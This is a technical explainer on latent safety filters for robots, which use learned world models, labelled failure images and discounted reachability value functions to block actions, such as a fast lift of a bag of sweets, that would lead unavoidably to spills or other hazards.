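# Latent safety filters: constraining a robot or AI agent through the states of a learned world model

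## What a latent safety filter is and what it is made of

A latent safety filter is software that checks each action a robot is about to take and substitutes another if the first would lead to a hazard. It checks actions inside a world model, which is a learned model that compresses observations, such as camera images, into a vector of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how that vector changes when the robot acts. The method is meant for hazards that people recognise at a glance but cannot put into a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gave the method its present form. In the paper's best-known example, a robot arm has to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling them.

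Spilled sweets are easy to see in a picture but hard to define mathematically. An engineer would need coordinates for the bag, its folds and every sweet inside, and a distance between those coordinates that reaches zero when a sweet falls out. No one has such a formula, and cameras don't provide the coordinates. An alarm triggered by the sight of sweets on the table would also go off too late, because an arm that grips the bag badly and starts to lift may already have made the spill unavoidable while every sweet is still in the bag. Homes have many similar hazards. In *Robot Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance*, a talk at Carnegie Mellon University, Nakamura mentions coffee that overflows because the robot pours too fast, and a mug that brings other dishes down with it when the robot pulls it too quickly from a cupboard.

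### Safety filters before world models

Safety filters are older than world models of this kind. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines one as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and changes its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. The intended action comes from a task policy, which can be anything that proposes actions to get the job done, such as a neural network, a planner or a person with a joystick. A monitor checks each proposed action, and a fallback, here called the safety policy, provides actions meant only to keep the system safe. In the simplest design, the filter is a switch that sends the proposed action to the motors unchanged if it passes the check and sends the safety policy's action if it doesn't.

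This arrangement is useful because the filter needs no knowledge of the task. Hsu and colleagues show that an ideal filter, which overrides only actions that would take the system out of the largest possible safe region, still lets the robot achieve the best task performance that safety permits. One team can therefore build the task policy without considering safety while another builds the filter. Real filters fall short of this ideal. They can be too lax to prevent accidents, or so strict that they stop the robot from working, in the extreme case by preventing it from moving at all.

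To build a classical filter, an engineer has to specify three things by hand: the state, the dynamics and a formula for the hazard. The state is a list of variables, such as positions and speeds, that is enough to predict what happens next. The dynamics are the equation that turns the present state and an action into the next state. The hazard formula is usually the distance to an obstacle, counted as negative inside the obstacle. A computer can then work out on a grid which states are safe, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six.

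Learned approximations have moved that limit, and the classical approach works very well when someone can write down the model. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, used an eight-variable vehicle model to filter the driving of a full-scale car near the limit of its grip. The car stayed within its lateral boundaries in every session, at accelerations close to 1 g. But a car on a track has known physics, and the boundary it must not cross is a line on the ground. The bag of sweets meets none of the three requirements. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, describe the difficulties that robots acting directly from camera images face more generally: soft objects have complicated states that the cameras show only in part, a simulator may not exist, and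 the constraint may be extremely hard to specify.

### The world model

A world model replaces the hand-written state and the hand-written dynamics with learned ones. The encoder maps an observation $o_t$ to a latent state $z_t$. The latent dynamics predict the next latent state from the current one and an action:

$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} \sim f(z_t, a_t).$$

Many world models also have a decoder, which turns a latent state back into a picture. A model may compress two colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, which amount to 98,304 numbers, into a latent state of 512 numbers.

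Two architectures recur in this literature. The older is the recurrent state-space model used in Dreamer, an agent that learns to act from images (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019, *Dream to Control*). Its encoder computes each latent state from the new image, the previous latent state and the previous action. Its latent dynamics model estimates the same state without the image. Training pulls the two estimates together and usually also trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the latent state. Because each state builds on the last, it can include information missing from a single frame, such as how fast an object is moving. The model predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state, so it can represent different outcomes of the same action. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, give the example of a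 robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may serve the egg or flip it, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which cannot be determined from the camera image.

The other architecture, DINO-WM, starts from vision that someone else has already trained. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, took DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and froze it. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and gives a vector of features for each patch, and these vectors together are the latent state. The only part of the world model that still has to learn is a transformer, which takes the features and actions of the last few frames and predicts the features of the next one. Its training loss is the squared distance between prediction and fact,

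$$\left\| \hat z_{t+1} - E(o_{t+1}) \right\|^2 .$$

The filter does not need the model to reconstruct images, but Zhou and colleagues separately trained a decoder so that people could look at the predictions.

Each architecture has an advantage and a drawback for a safety filter. DINO-WM uses features learned from far more images than a robotics laboratory could collect, but those features were not chosen for predicting whether sweets will spill, and its frozen encoder cannot learn new ones. Dreamer's encoder learns from the robot's own experience, but it mostly learns what helps to reconstruct the image, so it may miss a detail that determines whether the bag will spill if that detail takes up very few pixels. Nakamura and colleagues built filters on both architectures.

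Either kind of model can produce imagined rollouts. The encoder processes one real observation (or a short history of them), then the latent dynamics predict the next latent state under some action and use each prediction as the input for the next. Hafner and colleagues gave their model the first five images of a recording and had it predict the following 45 steps from the actions alone. Because the latent state is compact, thousands of such rollouts can run in parallel. An engineer can therefore simulate spilling the sweets thousands of times without moving the robot. But the model must first learn from recordings that include a few real spills. Nakamura and colleagues' data include unsafe demonstrations and random motion as well as successes. The predictions also drift, because errors in single steps can compound when a model runs on its own predictions, as Yu, Li and colleagues (2026)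 point out in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*.

### The failure set and the unsafe set

The failure set contains the latent states in which the hazard has already occurred, such as those where the sweets are on the table. The unsafe set contains those states and every state from which the robot can no longer avoid the hazard. Hsu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Much of the method consists of computing the unsafe set from the failure set.

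Suppose a robot pulls a block out from under a stack. Once the stack leans too far for the arm to steady it, the fall is unavoidable, although no block has fallen yet. A perfect detector of fallen blocks would correctly detect nothing until a block fell, which is too late to prevent the fall. A safety filter has to act earlier, while the arm can still steady the stack.

People can label the failure set by looking at images, since the hazard is visible in them. The rest of the unsafe set has to be computed from imagined rollouts, because people cannot reliably recognize it in images, where a stack that is bound to fall may still look fine. The unsafe set also depends on what the robot can still do to avoid failure. A drone with stronger brakes has a smaller unsafe set than a sluggish one in the same room, although the failure set, contact with the obstacle, is identical for both.

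### The parts in the order of building

Building a latent safety filter in the manner of Nakamura and colleagues goes roughly as follows.

1. Engineers record the robot acting, well and badly, and train the world model on the recordings. This yields the encoder and the latent dynamics.
2. People label recorded images as safe or failed. A classifier trained on the matching latent states becomes the margin function, which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it.
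3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm practises avoiding failure in imagined rollouts. It produces the safety value function, which gives for each latent state the lowest margin that the robot will meet under its best effort to stay safe. A negative value means that the state is in the unsafe set.
4. The same training produces the safety policy, whose actions keep that value as high as possible.
5. Someone chooses a threshold $\epsilon$, usually a little above zero to leave room for error, and connects the parts to the robot.

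At run time the encoder turns the current observation into $z_t$, and the filter applies one rule to the task policy's proposal $a^{\text{task}}_t$:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^{\text{task}}_t & \text{if } V(\hat z_{t+1}) \ge \epsilon, \text{ where } \hat z_{t+1} \text{ is the predicted result of } a^{\text{task}}_t,\\ \pi^{\text{safe}}(z_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $V$ is the safety value function and $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ is the safety policy. In practice, a network often scores the proposed action directly, without first computing the predicted state. The filter has to finish its computation within one control cycle. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, lists the conditions that any safety filter must meet to be effective: it must meet the control deadline, use a recent enough state estimate, and have a feasible alternative to the proposed action. These conditions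 apply equally to latent filters.

Builders vary this recipe, mostly in the second step. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sorts existing designs by how they use the safety labels. Some, like the recipe above, train a classifier on top of a finished world model. Others use the labels when training the world model itself, so that the latent state has to keep the information the labels depend on. A few leave the world model unchanged and train a second encoder for safety.

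The encoder, latent dynamics, margin function, safety value function and safety policy are all learned, and each can be wrong in its own way. The encoder may map an intact bag and a torn one to the same latent state. The latent dynamics may predict that the sweets stay put when they would slide. The margin function may misjudge a kind of spill that no one labelled, the value function is only an approximation, and the safety policy may fail to prevent an avoidable spill. Only the comparison with the threshold, a single line of code, is not learned. Hsu and colleagues had already warned that filters with neural networks as value functions come with no guarantees, even for systems with a known state.

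These errors also spread between parts, because the value function learns from imagined rollouts and inherits their mistakes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the dangerous case, in which the world model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions. The value function then becomes overconfident, and the filter steps in late. The problem is worst in situations unlike the training data, where a filter can miss even kinds of failure it was built to prevent, according to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). Classical filters also rely on imperfect models, but an engineer can read and dispute a classical state because it contains quantities such as a distance in metres, whereas a single entry of a latent state has no agreed physical meaning.

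### Origin and use so far

Researchers were putting constraints into latent spaces before 2025. In *LS3*, Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) compressed images to 32 numbers, learned dynamics and a classifier for constraint violations in that space, and had a planner favour plans that ended in a learned "safe set". A state belonged to that set if the robot had earlier completed its task from there, which tied safety to one task. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) then proposed applying control theory's safety filters to the learned representations of generative AI. Its example is a chatbot whose reply should specify a microwave-safe bowl. Nakamura and colleagues presented their version at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in June 2025. It computed safety inside the latent space of a world model, without reference to any task, and most later work has kept this approach and changed one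 part of it. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the hazard at run time with an image, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) lets the user describe it in words. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter on four two-armed robots and found that it reduced collisions on a fifth not used in training.

Few latent safety filters have been tested on physical robots. Most of the hardware results come from a Franka arm, a common research manipulator, which the filters have kept from spilling bags and toppling clutter. In the latest of these results, Seo and Bajcsy report that a filter that takes pessimistic outcomes into account reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Yu and colleagues tested a related technique in real-robot navigation. They trained the latent dynamics to respond more strongly to changes of action, which made unfamiliar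 situations easier to detect and planning safer. The other results come largely from simulation, including the five robots of Tabbara and colleagues and the navigation task of Mootz and colleagues, in which a ball has to get past a block. The Franka results share an author, Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University, so there is little independent replication on hardware yet. None of these papers mentions a latent safety filter in commercial use.

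## Turning a hazard into a constraint with labelled examples

After the world model, the next part to build is the margin function, which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. A classifier can learn this function from pictures labelled "spilled" or "not spilled", and almost anyone can label them.

### The margin function and its loss

Nakamura and colleagues start from two sets of images, one safe and one failed. The encoder $E$ turns each image into a latent state, and a small neural network $\ell$, two or three layers deep, gives that state a score. Training adjusts the network to make this loss small:

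$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{o^+}\max\bigl(0,\ \delta-\ell(E(o^+))\bigr)\;+\;\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{o^-}\max\bigl(0,\ \delta+\ell(E(o^-))\bigr).$$

The first sum runs over the safe images $o^+$, the second over the failed images $o^-$, and $\delta$ is a positive constant. A safe image costs nothing once its score reaches $\delta$, and a failed image costs nothing once its score is down to $-\delta$. Short of those marks the cost rises in a straight line, and the bend in the graph gives this "hinge loss" its name. Suppose $\delta = 0.5$ and the network has scored four images:

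| Image | Score | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, bag upright | 0.8 | max(0, 0.5 − 0.8) | 0 |
| Safe, bag tilted | 0.2 | max(0, 0.5 − 0.2) | 0.3 |
| Failed, a few sweets out | 0.1 | max(0, 0.5 + 0.1) | 0.6 |
| Failed, bag empty | −0.7 | max(0, 0.5 − 0.7) | 0 |

The average loss is 0.15 for the safe images and 0.3 for the failed ones, so the total loss is 0.45. The tilted bag's score has the right sign but still adds to the loss because it is too close to zero.

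The constant $\delta$ must be positive to prevent a network from achieving a perfect loss by giving every image a score of zero. With a positive $\delta$, any network that gives all images the same score has a loss of at least $2\delta$, here 1.0, and can only go lower by giving the two sets different scores. Dividing each sum by its own number of images also matters because failures are usually rare. It gives the failed images half the weight even if there are only ten among a thousand.

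However, the scores don't measure distance from failure. The loss is the same for a safe score of 0.5 as for one of 50, so two equally bad spills can get very different scores. Nakamura and colleagues therefore squash the scores into the range from −1 to 1 before computing anything from them. Even then, a margin of 0.3 can't be converted into centimetres or seconds from a spill. Some builders also control how steeply the score changes between safe and failed states, as in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025).

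### Who labels, and where failure begins

Labelling by hand takes little time if the hazard is irreversible, because the labeller only has to find the frame where the failure begins. Every earlier frame is safe and every later one is a failure. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories of the arm and the bag of sweets, and the lead author labelled them in about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds per trajectory. A hazard that comes and goes, such as a hand passing near a blade, would need a mark at every entry and exit.

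A second sensor can label the examples instead of a person. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm with an infrared camera and an ordinary colour camera on its wrist held a pan of wax over a hotplate. Software marked a frame as failed when the wax in the infrared image was brighter than the level corresponding to 72 °C. A colour image may not reveal that temperature, so whether a filter with only a colour camera can use these labels is a separate problem.

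In simulation, examples can be labelled automatically. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes how to sample arrangements of a scene, label them with the simulator's own constraint and render them as images, which gives equal numbers of violations and non-violations. But the simulator can compute a label only if someone has already written a formula for the hazard. The approach is therefore convenient for benchmarks and suits hazards that people can define but the robot can't measure during operation. It does little for hazards that are hard to define by formula, such as a torn bag.

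Nakamura and colleagues suggested that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, might eventually do the labelling. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* proposes using such models either as the margin function or as weak annotators, whose labels would train a classifier. Any failure that the labelling model missed would enter the training as a safe image and raise that image's score, which is the dangerous kind of error. The paper reports a test of eleven models on images from 5,000 simulated trajectories, most of them made deliberately unsafe. Each model received one picture combining a view of the scene with a view from the wrist, and had to judge whether the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. This is hard because any displacement counts as a failure and a single picture doesn't show where the object stood before. An obvious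 spill should be easier to judge. The researchers also tested the models on short stretches of a trajectory to find out whether seeing the motion helps.

Labelling requires someone to decide where failure begins. In a simulated task of Nakamura and colleagues, an arm lifts a green block from between two red ones, and a red block counts as fallen once it leans to within 1 radian (about 57°) of the table. Until then, the arm may touch, push and tilt the red blocks, which a rule against collisions would forbid. Kim and colleagues also had an arm pour from an opaque bottle, and counted a spill once more than five grains of rice were visible outside it. They chose this rule so that the colour camera could confirm every failure. The 72 °C limit for wax, by contrast, depends on temperature, which the colour camera doesn't measure.

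If a single grain counted as a spill, the label would depend on a few pixels that the encoder may discard, but a threshold of half a bottle would let the filter allow smaller spills. A yes-or-no label also doesn't record how severe a spill is. Six grains of rice and a whole bottle on the floor get the same label, so the safety policy gains little from keeping an unavoidable spill small.

Labels can also miss what happens between frames, such as a robot's hand passing through a forbidden zone during an action and leaving before the next image. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) therefore counts a predicted step as unsafe if the hand breaks the constraint at any moment during the action. Mootz and colleagues label an action as hazardous if a backup policy can't recover from it, so their labels include danger that no image shows yet. Producing these labels requires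 running the backup policy after each recorded action, which is practical mainly in simulation.

Builders also choose when to train the classifier. Nakamura and colleagues trained it together with the world model in simulation, but after the world model on the real robot. Training it afterwards lets people label only some of the recordings and add a hazard without retraining the world model. But a classifier trained on a finished world model can't recover details that the encoder has dropped. Mootz and colleagues compared both options against a third, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. In their simulated navigation task, the filter with the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions when all the filters had the same limit on missed hazards.

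### Why the recordings must contain failures

Training a margin function requires images of failures as well as safe images. Without failures, the second sum in the loss disappears, and a network can reach zero loss by giving every image a high score. The world model also needs failures in its training data, because the filter can avoid only outcomes that the model can predict. If no recording shows sweets leaving the bag, the imagined rollouts probably won't either. Nakamura and colleagues therefore included 150 demonstrations in which the sweets spilled, along with 150 clean lifts and 1,000 trajectories of random motion.

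Spilling a bag wastes some sweets and requires a little sweeping. Collecting examples of breakage the same way might take 150 broken mugs, and no one could do it for injuries. Records of past accidents help where they exist, but they may hold few examples of any one kind. Simulation avoids the damage, but the hazards that simulators reproduce well are mostly those that least need a learned model. Rehearsing a dangerous motion harmlessly is only a partial substitute, because the recordings show the motion without the harm it would cause. Nakamura and colleagues, for example, sealed a bag from the inside to record risky lifts without spills, then used the recordings to train a bad task policy for testing the filter.

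### Learning from a person who stops the robot

Because failures can do damage, it is important to learn from few of them. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, used 25 to 52 failures in their experiments. A person watches the robot, often in simulation, and stops it when its behaviour becomes unsafe. The method stores the state at each stop, called an error state, and raises a warning whenever the robot's state comes too close to a stored one, so it needs no neural-network classifier.

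The stored states themselves determine how close is too close. For each of the $N$ error states, the method measures the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others, then sorts these $N$ distances. If the user tolerates a miss rate of $\alpha$, the warning radius is the distance at position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

With 25 error states and a tolerated miss rate of 20%, $k$ is 20.8 rounded up to 21, so the radius is the 21st smallest distance. If future failures arise in the same way as the stored ones, a new error state falls within that radius of a stored one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A failing run has to pass through its error state, so the system misses at most a share $\alpha$ of failing runs on average. This guarantee holds for any distance measure, though a poor one produces more false alarms. With only 25 examples, the method can't guarantee a miss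 rate below 1 in 26, or about 3.8%.

The distance can be measured between latent states. In one test by Feldman and colleagues, a researcher watched 200 simulated flights of a camera-guided quadcopter and stopped the 45 that seemed bound to miss a gate. The team tried several ways of compressing each image to 400 numbers, and the rate of missed hazards stayed below the chosen level with all of them. With so little data, a classical linear compression gave fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

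A warning is useful only if the robot can act on it. In a simulation with obstacles that its planner didn't know about, a quadcopter crashed in 52% of flights. It crashed in 14% of 50 flights when a warning made it steer towards a previously recorded safe flight, and in 32% when the planner was simply forbidden to enter the suspect region. The forbidden region covered the places where the original planner had failed, but the constrained planner took new paths and hit the corners of the obstacles. Any constraint learned from one policy's failures has this limitation, since a changed policy can fail in ways that nobody has labelled.

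Feldman and colleagues also measured what happens when the examples leave out a kind of failure. They aimed for a miss rate of 5% and varied how often the quadcopter started on each side of a room. When a quarter of the failed training flights had started on one side, the miss rate stayed near 5% regardless of how often later flights started there. When none had started there, the miss rate rose sharply as later flights from that side became more common. Including some examples of each kind of failure therefore matters more than matching how often each kind occurs.

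People also disagree about what is unsafe, for instance about how fast a quadcopter may fly near them. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a suspect region from each labeller's examples and checking whether it covers the other labeller's error states. If it doesn't, the robot can avoid both regions. For their hardware test, one of the researchers stopped 52 of 100 simulated flights, for reasons such as passing too low over a table or through a ladder. In 30 real flights, the modified quadcopter flew higher over the table and kept out of the ladder. These flights were compared with simulated flights of the original policy, so the test didn't measure whether real accidents decreased.

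This method has no world model to predict which states lead to failure, so the person has to identify them by stopping the robot early or by marking a state a few steps before the failure. That works for a quadcopter visibly drifting past a gate, but less well for a stack of blocks that still looks stable after its fall has become unavoidable.

### A constraint given as an image

A margin function for spills doesn't help a robot keep crumbs off a laptop. A new hazard normally requires new labels and a new safety value function. *AnySafe* avoids this by letting the user show the robot, at run time, a picture of what must not happen. In the test task, the robot swept small objects across a table with a brush. A corner that is forbidden on one occasion may be the right place for the objects on the next.

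The encoder turns the user's picture into a latent state $z_c$. The filter then needs a measure of how closely the current latent state $z$ resembles it. Raw latent states compare badly, because they contain much that has nothing to do with the hazard. *AnySafe* therefore adds a small network $P$, the failure projector, which maps latent states into a space where similarity follows closeness to failure. The margin is

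$$\tilde\ell(z; z_c) = -\cos\bigl(P(z), P(z_c)\bigr).$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the margin is lowest when the scene matches the forbidden picture. A state is in the failure set if its margin is at or below a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = -0.8$, for example, the failure set contains every state with a similarity of at least 0.8.

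The procedure sets $\tau$ using held-out pairs of images labelled as similar or not. It computes the margins of the $N$ similar pairs, sorts them from smallest to largest and picks the value at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$. With 99 similar pairs and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest. A new pair that the user would call similar then falls inside the failure set with probability at least 90%. Feldman and colleagues use the same conformal calibration, but apply it to distance rather than similarity.

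The safety value function takes the forbidden state as a second input. Its output, $V(z; z_c)$, is the lowest margin the robot will reach from $z$ if it does its best to keep its state dissimilar to $z_c$. During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws a random image from the world model's recordings and learns to avoid it in imagined rollouts. Any image can serve as the hazard, so this stage needs no failure labels. At run time, the filter passes an action if the value of the predicted next state is above $\tau$, and otherwise hands control to a safety policy that also takes $z_c$ as input. The 90% figure applies only to the similarity measure. Using the same threshold on the value function assumes that its errors are small.

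The researchers tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a spot shown in a picture, a task where they could compare its results with exact answers. Across 50 different pictures, the adaptable filter's value function had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) of 94.2%. A filter trained for one fixed spot reached 96.5% on that spot. From 250 starting points where the car could stay safe, the adaptable filter's safety policy kept it safe in 92.4% of cases and the fixed filter's in 90.8%. The adaptable filter therefore performed about as well as the fixed one here. Without the projector, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

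However, the rest of the filter must not use the projector. When the value function received only projected states, the share of safe runs dropped to 50.4%, because the projection keeps the car's position, which determines whether it has failed, but discards its heading, which helps determine whether it is about to fail.

Calibration also let the user control how cautious the car was. When positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres of each other were labelled similar, the car's closest approach to the forbidden spot averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively.

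A person used a real Franka arm to sweep chocolates towards forbidden regions in 30 recorded trajectories, each with a different constraint. The arm then replayed the motions with the adaptable filter running, and less than 2% of the recorded distances fell below the permitted minimum. Three fixed filters, each for a different region, did worse because many of the pictures matched none of those regions exactly. When a picture placed the hazard between two of the regions, only the adaptable filter detected it.

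The user can specify only certain constraints with a picture. The method assumes that the world model saw the constraint image during training, and the projector needs detailed similarity labels. In both experiments, those labels measured position, using the car's coordinates in one and the objects' pixel coordinates in the other. A picture of chocolates in a corner could mean that nothing may enter the corner, or that nobody may stack chocolates. When training the projector, the engineer decides which meaning applies, and the user then chooses only the place.

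### Which hazards can be specified this way

A hazard must meet similar conditions for all these methods. It must appear in the robot's sensor data, a person or an instrument must be able to label it, and the recordings must contain examples of it. Some action must also be able to prevent it, or the filter can only detect it. Four hazards from ordinary robot work meet these conditions to different degrees.

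| Hazard | Visible to the robot | Can be labelled | Present in the data | Avoidable by an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spill | Yes | Yes, in seconds | Yes, cheaply | Yes, by a gentler lift |
| Scratch | Only close up and in good light | Yes, by inspection | Yes, on scrap pieces | Yes, by pressing less |
| Internal crack | No | Only with an instrument such as ultrasound | At the price of cracked parts | Perhaps, by limiting force |
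| Slow wear | Only gradually | No clear first failed frame | After months of use | Not by any single action |

The spill meets all the criteria, which is partly why researchers keep choosing it. A scratch is a borderline case because DINOv2 divides the Franka arm's images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a hairline scratch may barely change the features of one patch. A close-up camera would help. So would a force sensor, because images rarely show how hard a tool is pressing.

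An instrument could supply the labels for the internal crack, as the infrared camera did for the wax, but a cracked part and an intact one would still look the same in the robot's images. The classifier could tell them apart only if the robot carried the instrument during operation, or if the crack reliably followed from something visible, such as a drop.

Slow wear is the hazard least suited to this method. No single frame shows whether a bearing is good or worn, and each movement adds negligible damage, so the filter would never identify one action as the cause. Wear also develops over a much longer period than imagined rollouts cover. In their driving test, Nakamura and colleagues limited rollouts to 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, to stop them drifting away from the training data. An engineer can handle wear better by keeping a running total of hours and loads and setting a date to replace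 the part.

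## Computing which states lead unavoidably to the hazard

The margin function covers only the failure set. To find the rest of the unsafe set, we have to look ahead from each state and consider everything the robot could still do. Control engineers call this calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, its continuous-time counterpart. A robot with a world model acts in discrete steps, so the calculation needs only minima and maxima.

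### The worst margin under the best effort

Suppose the robot starts in latent state $z_0$ and takes actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$ that lead it through the states $z_1, z_2, \dots$. In symbols, the safety value is the lowest margin along the way under the best choice of actions:

$$V(z_0) = \max_{a_0, a_1, \dots}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(z_t).$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so enough high rewards can make up for a low one. Here the value is a minimum, so a single spill puts it below zero no matter what the arm does afterwards.

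Nobody can try out every endless sequence of actions, but the first step can be split off. The margin at $z_0$ is the same whatever the robot does next, and finding the best possible lowest margin from $z_1$ onwards is the original problem again with a new starting point. Writing $z'$ for the state that follows $z$ under action $a$, this gives

$$V(z) = \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\bigr\}.$$

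This is the safety Bellman equation. The safety policy takes the action that achieves the maximum:

$$\pi^{\text{safe}}(z) = \arg\max_a V(z').$$

The equation also implies that a fallback is available in time. $V(z)$ is the smaller of the two terms in the braces, so it never exceeds the second. From any state with a value of at least $\epsilon$, some action therefore leads to another such state, and the safety policy takes that action. If the filter refuses every action that would leave this set of states, the robot can stay inside it indefinitely. This holds if the value function is exact and the model correctly predicts what follows each action.

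### Five states of a bag

A toy version of the bag of sweets has five states. From rest, the arm must lift the bag either slowly or fast. It can hold a slow lift indefinitely. A fast lift always leads to tipping, and tipping always leads to a spill.

| State | Margin | Next state | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag at rest | 1.0 | Slow lift or fast lift | 0.8 |
| Slow lift | 0.8 | Slow lift | 0.8 |
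| Fast lift | 0.6 | Tipping | −1 |
| Tipping | 0.2 | Spilled | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | −1 |

The values in the last column are calculated by working backwards. The tipping bag gets min(0.2, −1) = −1, and the fast lift gets min(0.6, −1) = −1. The bag at rest gets 0.8, the smaller of its own margin, 1.0, and the higher of its two successors' values, 0.8. The failure set contains only the spilled bag, while the unsafe set also contains the tipping bag and the fast lift.

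The filter of Nakamura and colleagues uses the world model to predict the state that the proposed action would produce, then checks the value of that state. A filter that checked only the margin would allow the fast lift, which has a comfortable margin of 0.6. A filter that checked only the value of the current state would also allow it, because the bag at rest has a value of 0.8. Once the arm was lifting fast, the value would be −1 and no action could avoid the hazard.

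### Why the equation needs a discount

The values in the table satisfy the safety Bellman equation, but so does a value of −1 for every state. In any problem, any constant at or below the lowest margin solves the equation. A filter using the all-negative solution would block even the slow lift.

The ambiguity comes from the slow lift, which leads back to itself. Its equation is $V = \min\{0.8, V\}$, which every number up to 0.8 satisfies. A calculation that starts from the margins and works downwards finds the right answer here. But a neural network starts from arbitrary guesses, and if its guess for the slow lift is −1, applying the equation will never change it.

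Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the remedy that latent safety filters use. They added a discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\bigr\}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a wrong guess of −1 for the slow lift becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.82 after one update and −0.658 after two. It turns positive at the eighth update and then approaches 0.8.

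The same thing happens in every problem. If two guesses, $V$ and $W$, differ by at most $d$ in every state, their best successor values also differ by at most $d$, and taking the minimum with the same margin can't widen the gap. The term $(1-\gamma)\ell(z)$ is identical for both, and the factor $\gamma$ shrinks the remaining difference, so updating every state once brings the guesses to within $\gamma d$ of each other. There can't be two different solutions, because an update would leave both unchanged and yet bring them closer together.

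Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the update remains a contraction with random outcomes and an adversary who disturbs the robot, as long as the policy stays fixed. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) points out that a contraction lets the computation start from any function, because the error from a wrong start gradually shrinks.

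Discounting can also be interpreted as a probability $1-\gamma$ that the episode ends at each step, as *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. If the episode ends, only the present margin counts. An episode lasts ten steps on average with $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten thousand with $\gamma = 0.9999$.

For the bag, $\gamma = 0.9$ gives these values:

$$
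\begin{aligned}
V(\text{spilled}) &= 0.1(-1) + 0.9\min\{-1, -1\} = -1\\
V(\text{tipping}) &= 0.1(0.2) + 0.9\min\{0.2, -1\} = -0.88\\
V(\text{fast lift}) &= 0.1(0.6) + 0.9\min\{0.6, -0.88\} = -0.732\\
V(\text{slow lift}) &= 0.1(0.8) + 0.9\min\{0.8, 0.8\} = 0.8\\
V(\text{at rest}) &= 0.1(1.0) + 0.9\min\{1.0, \max(0.8, -0.732)\} = 0.82
\end{aligned}
$$

The signs match those in the table, so a filter with a threshold of zero still blocks the fast lift and allows the slow one.

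### What the discount costs

Three of the five discounted values are higher than the true values, and the other two are equal to them. A state's true value never exceeds its margin, so mixing in a share of the margin can raise the result but never lower it. Discounting can therefore make a doomed state look safe, but not the reverse.

Imagine a longer path to the spill on which every state has a margin of 0.6, with no way off. The spilled state has a value of −1, and each earlier state has the value 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (value of the next state). The value $k$ steps before the failure is then

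$$V_k = 0.6 - 1.6 \cdot 0.9^k.$$

The value is +0.04 ten steps before the spill and −0.02 nine steps before it. A filter with a threshold of zero would let the robot enter this path at ten steps and intervene one step later, when nothing can prevent the spill. Discounting removes the guarantee that a fallback is available, because a discounted value can fall from one step to the next even under the best action.

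A discount factor closer to 1 pushes the problem further away. On the same path, and at the 15 actions per second of the real robot arm, the filter misses the danger from these distances:

| Discount factor | First doomed state with a positive value | Time before the spill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.7 seconds |
| 0.99 | 98 steps | 6.5 seconds |
| 0.999 | 981 steps | 65 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 9,808 steps | 11 minutes |

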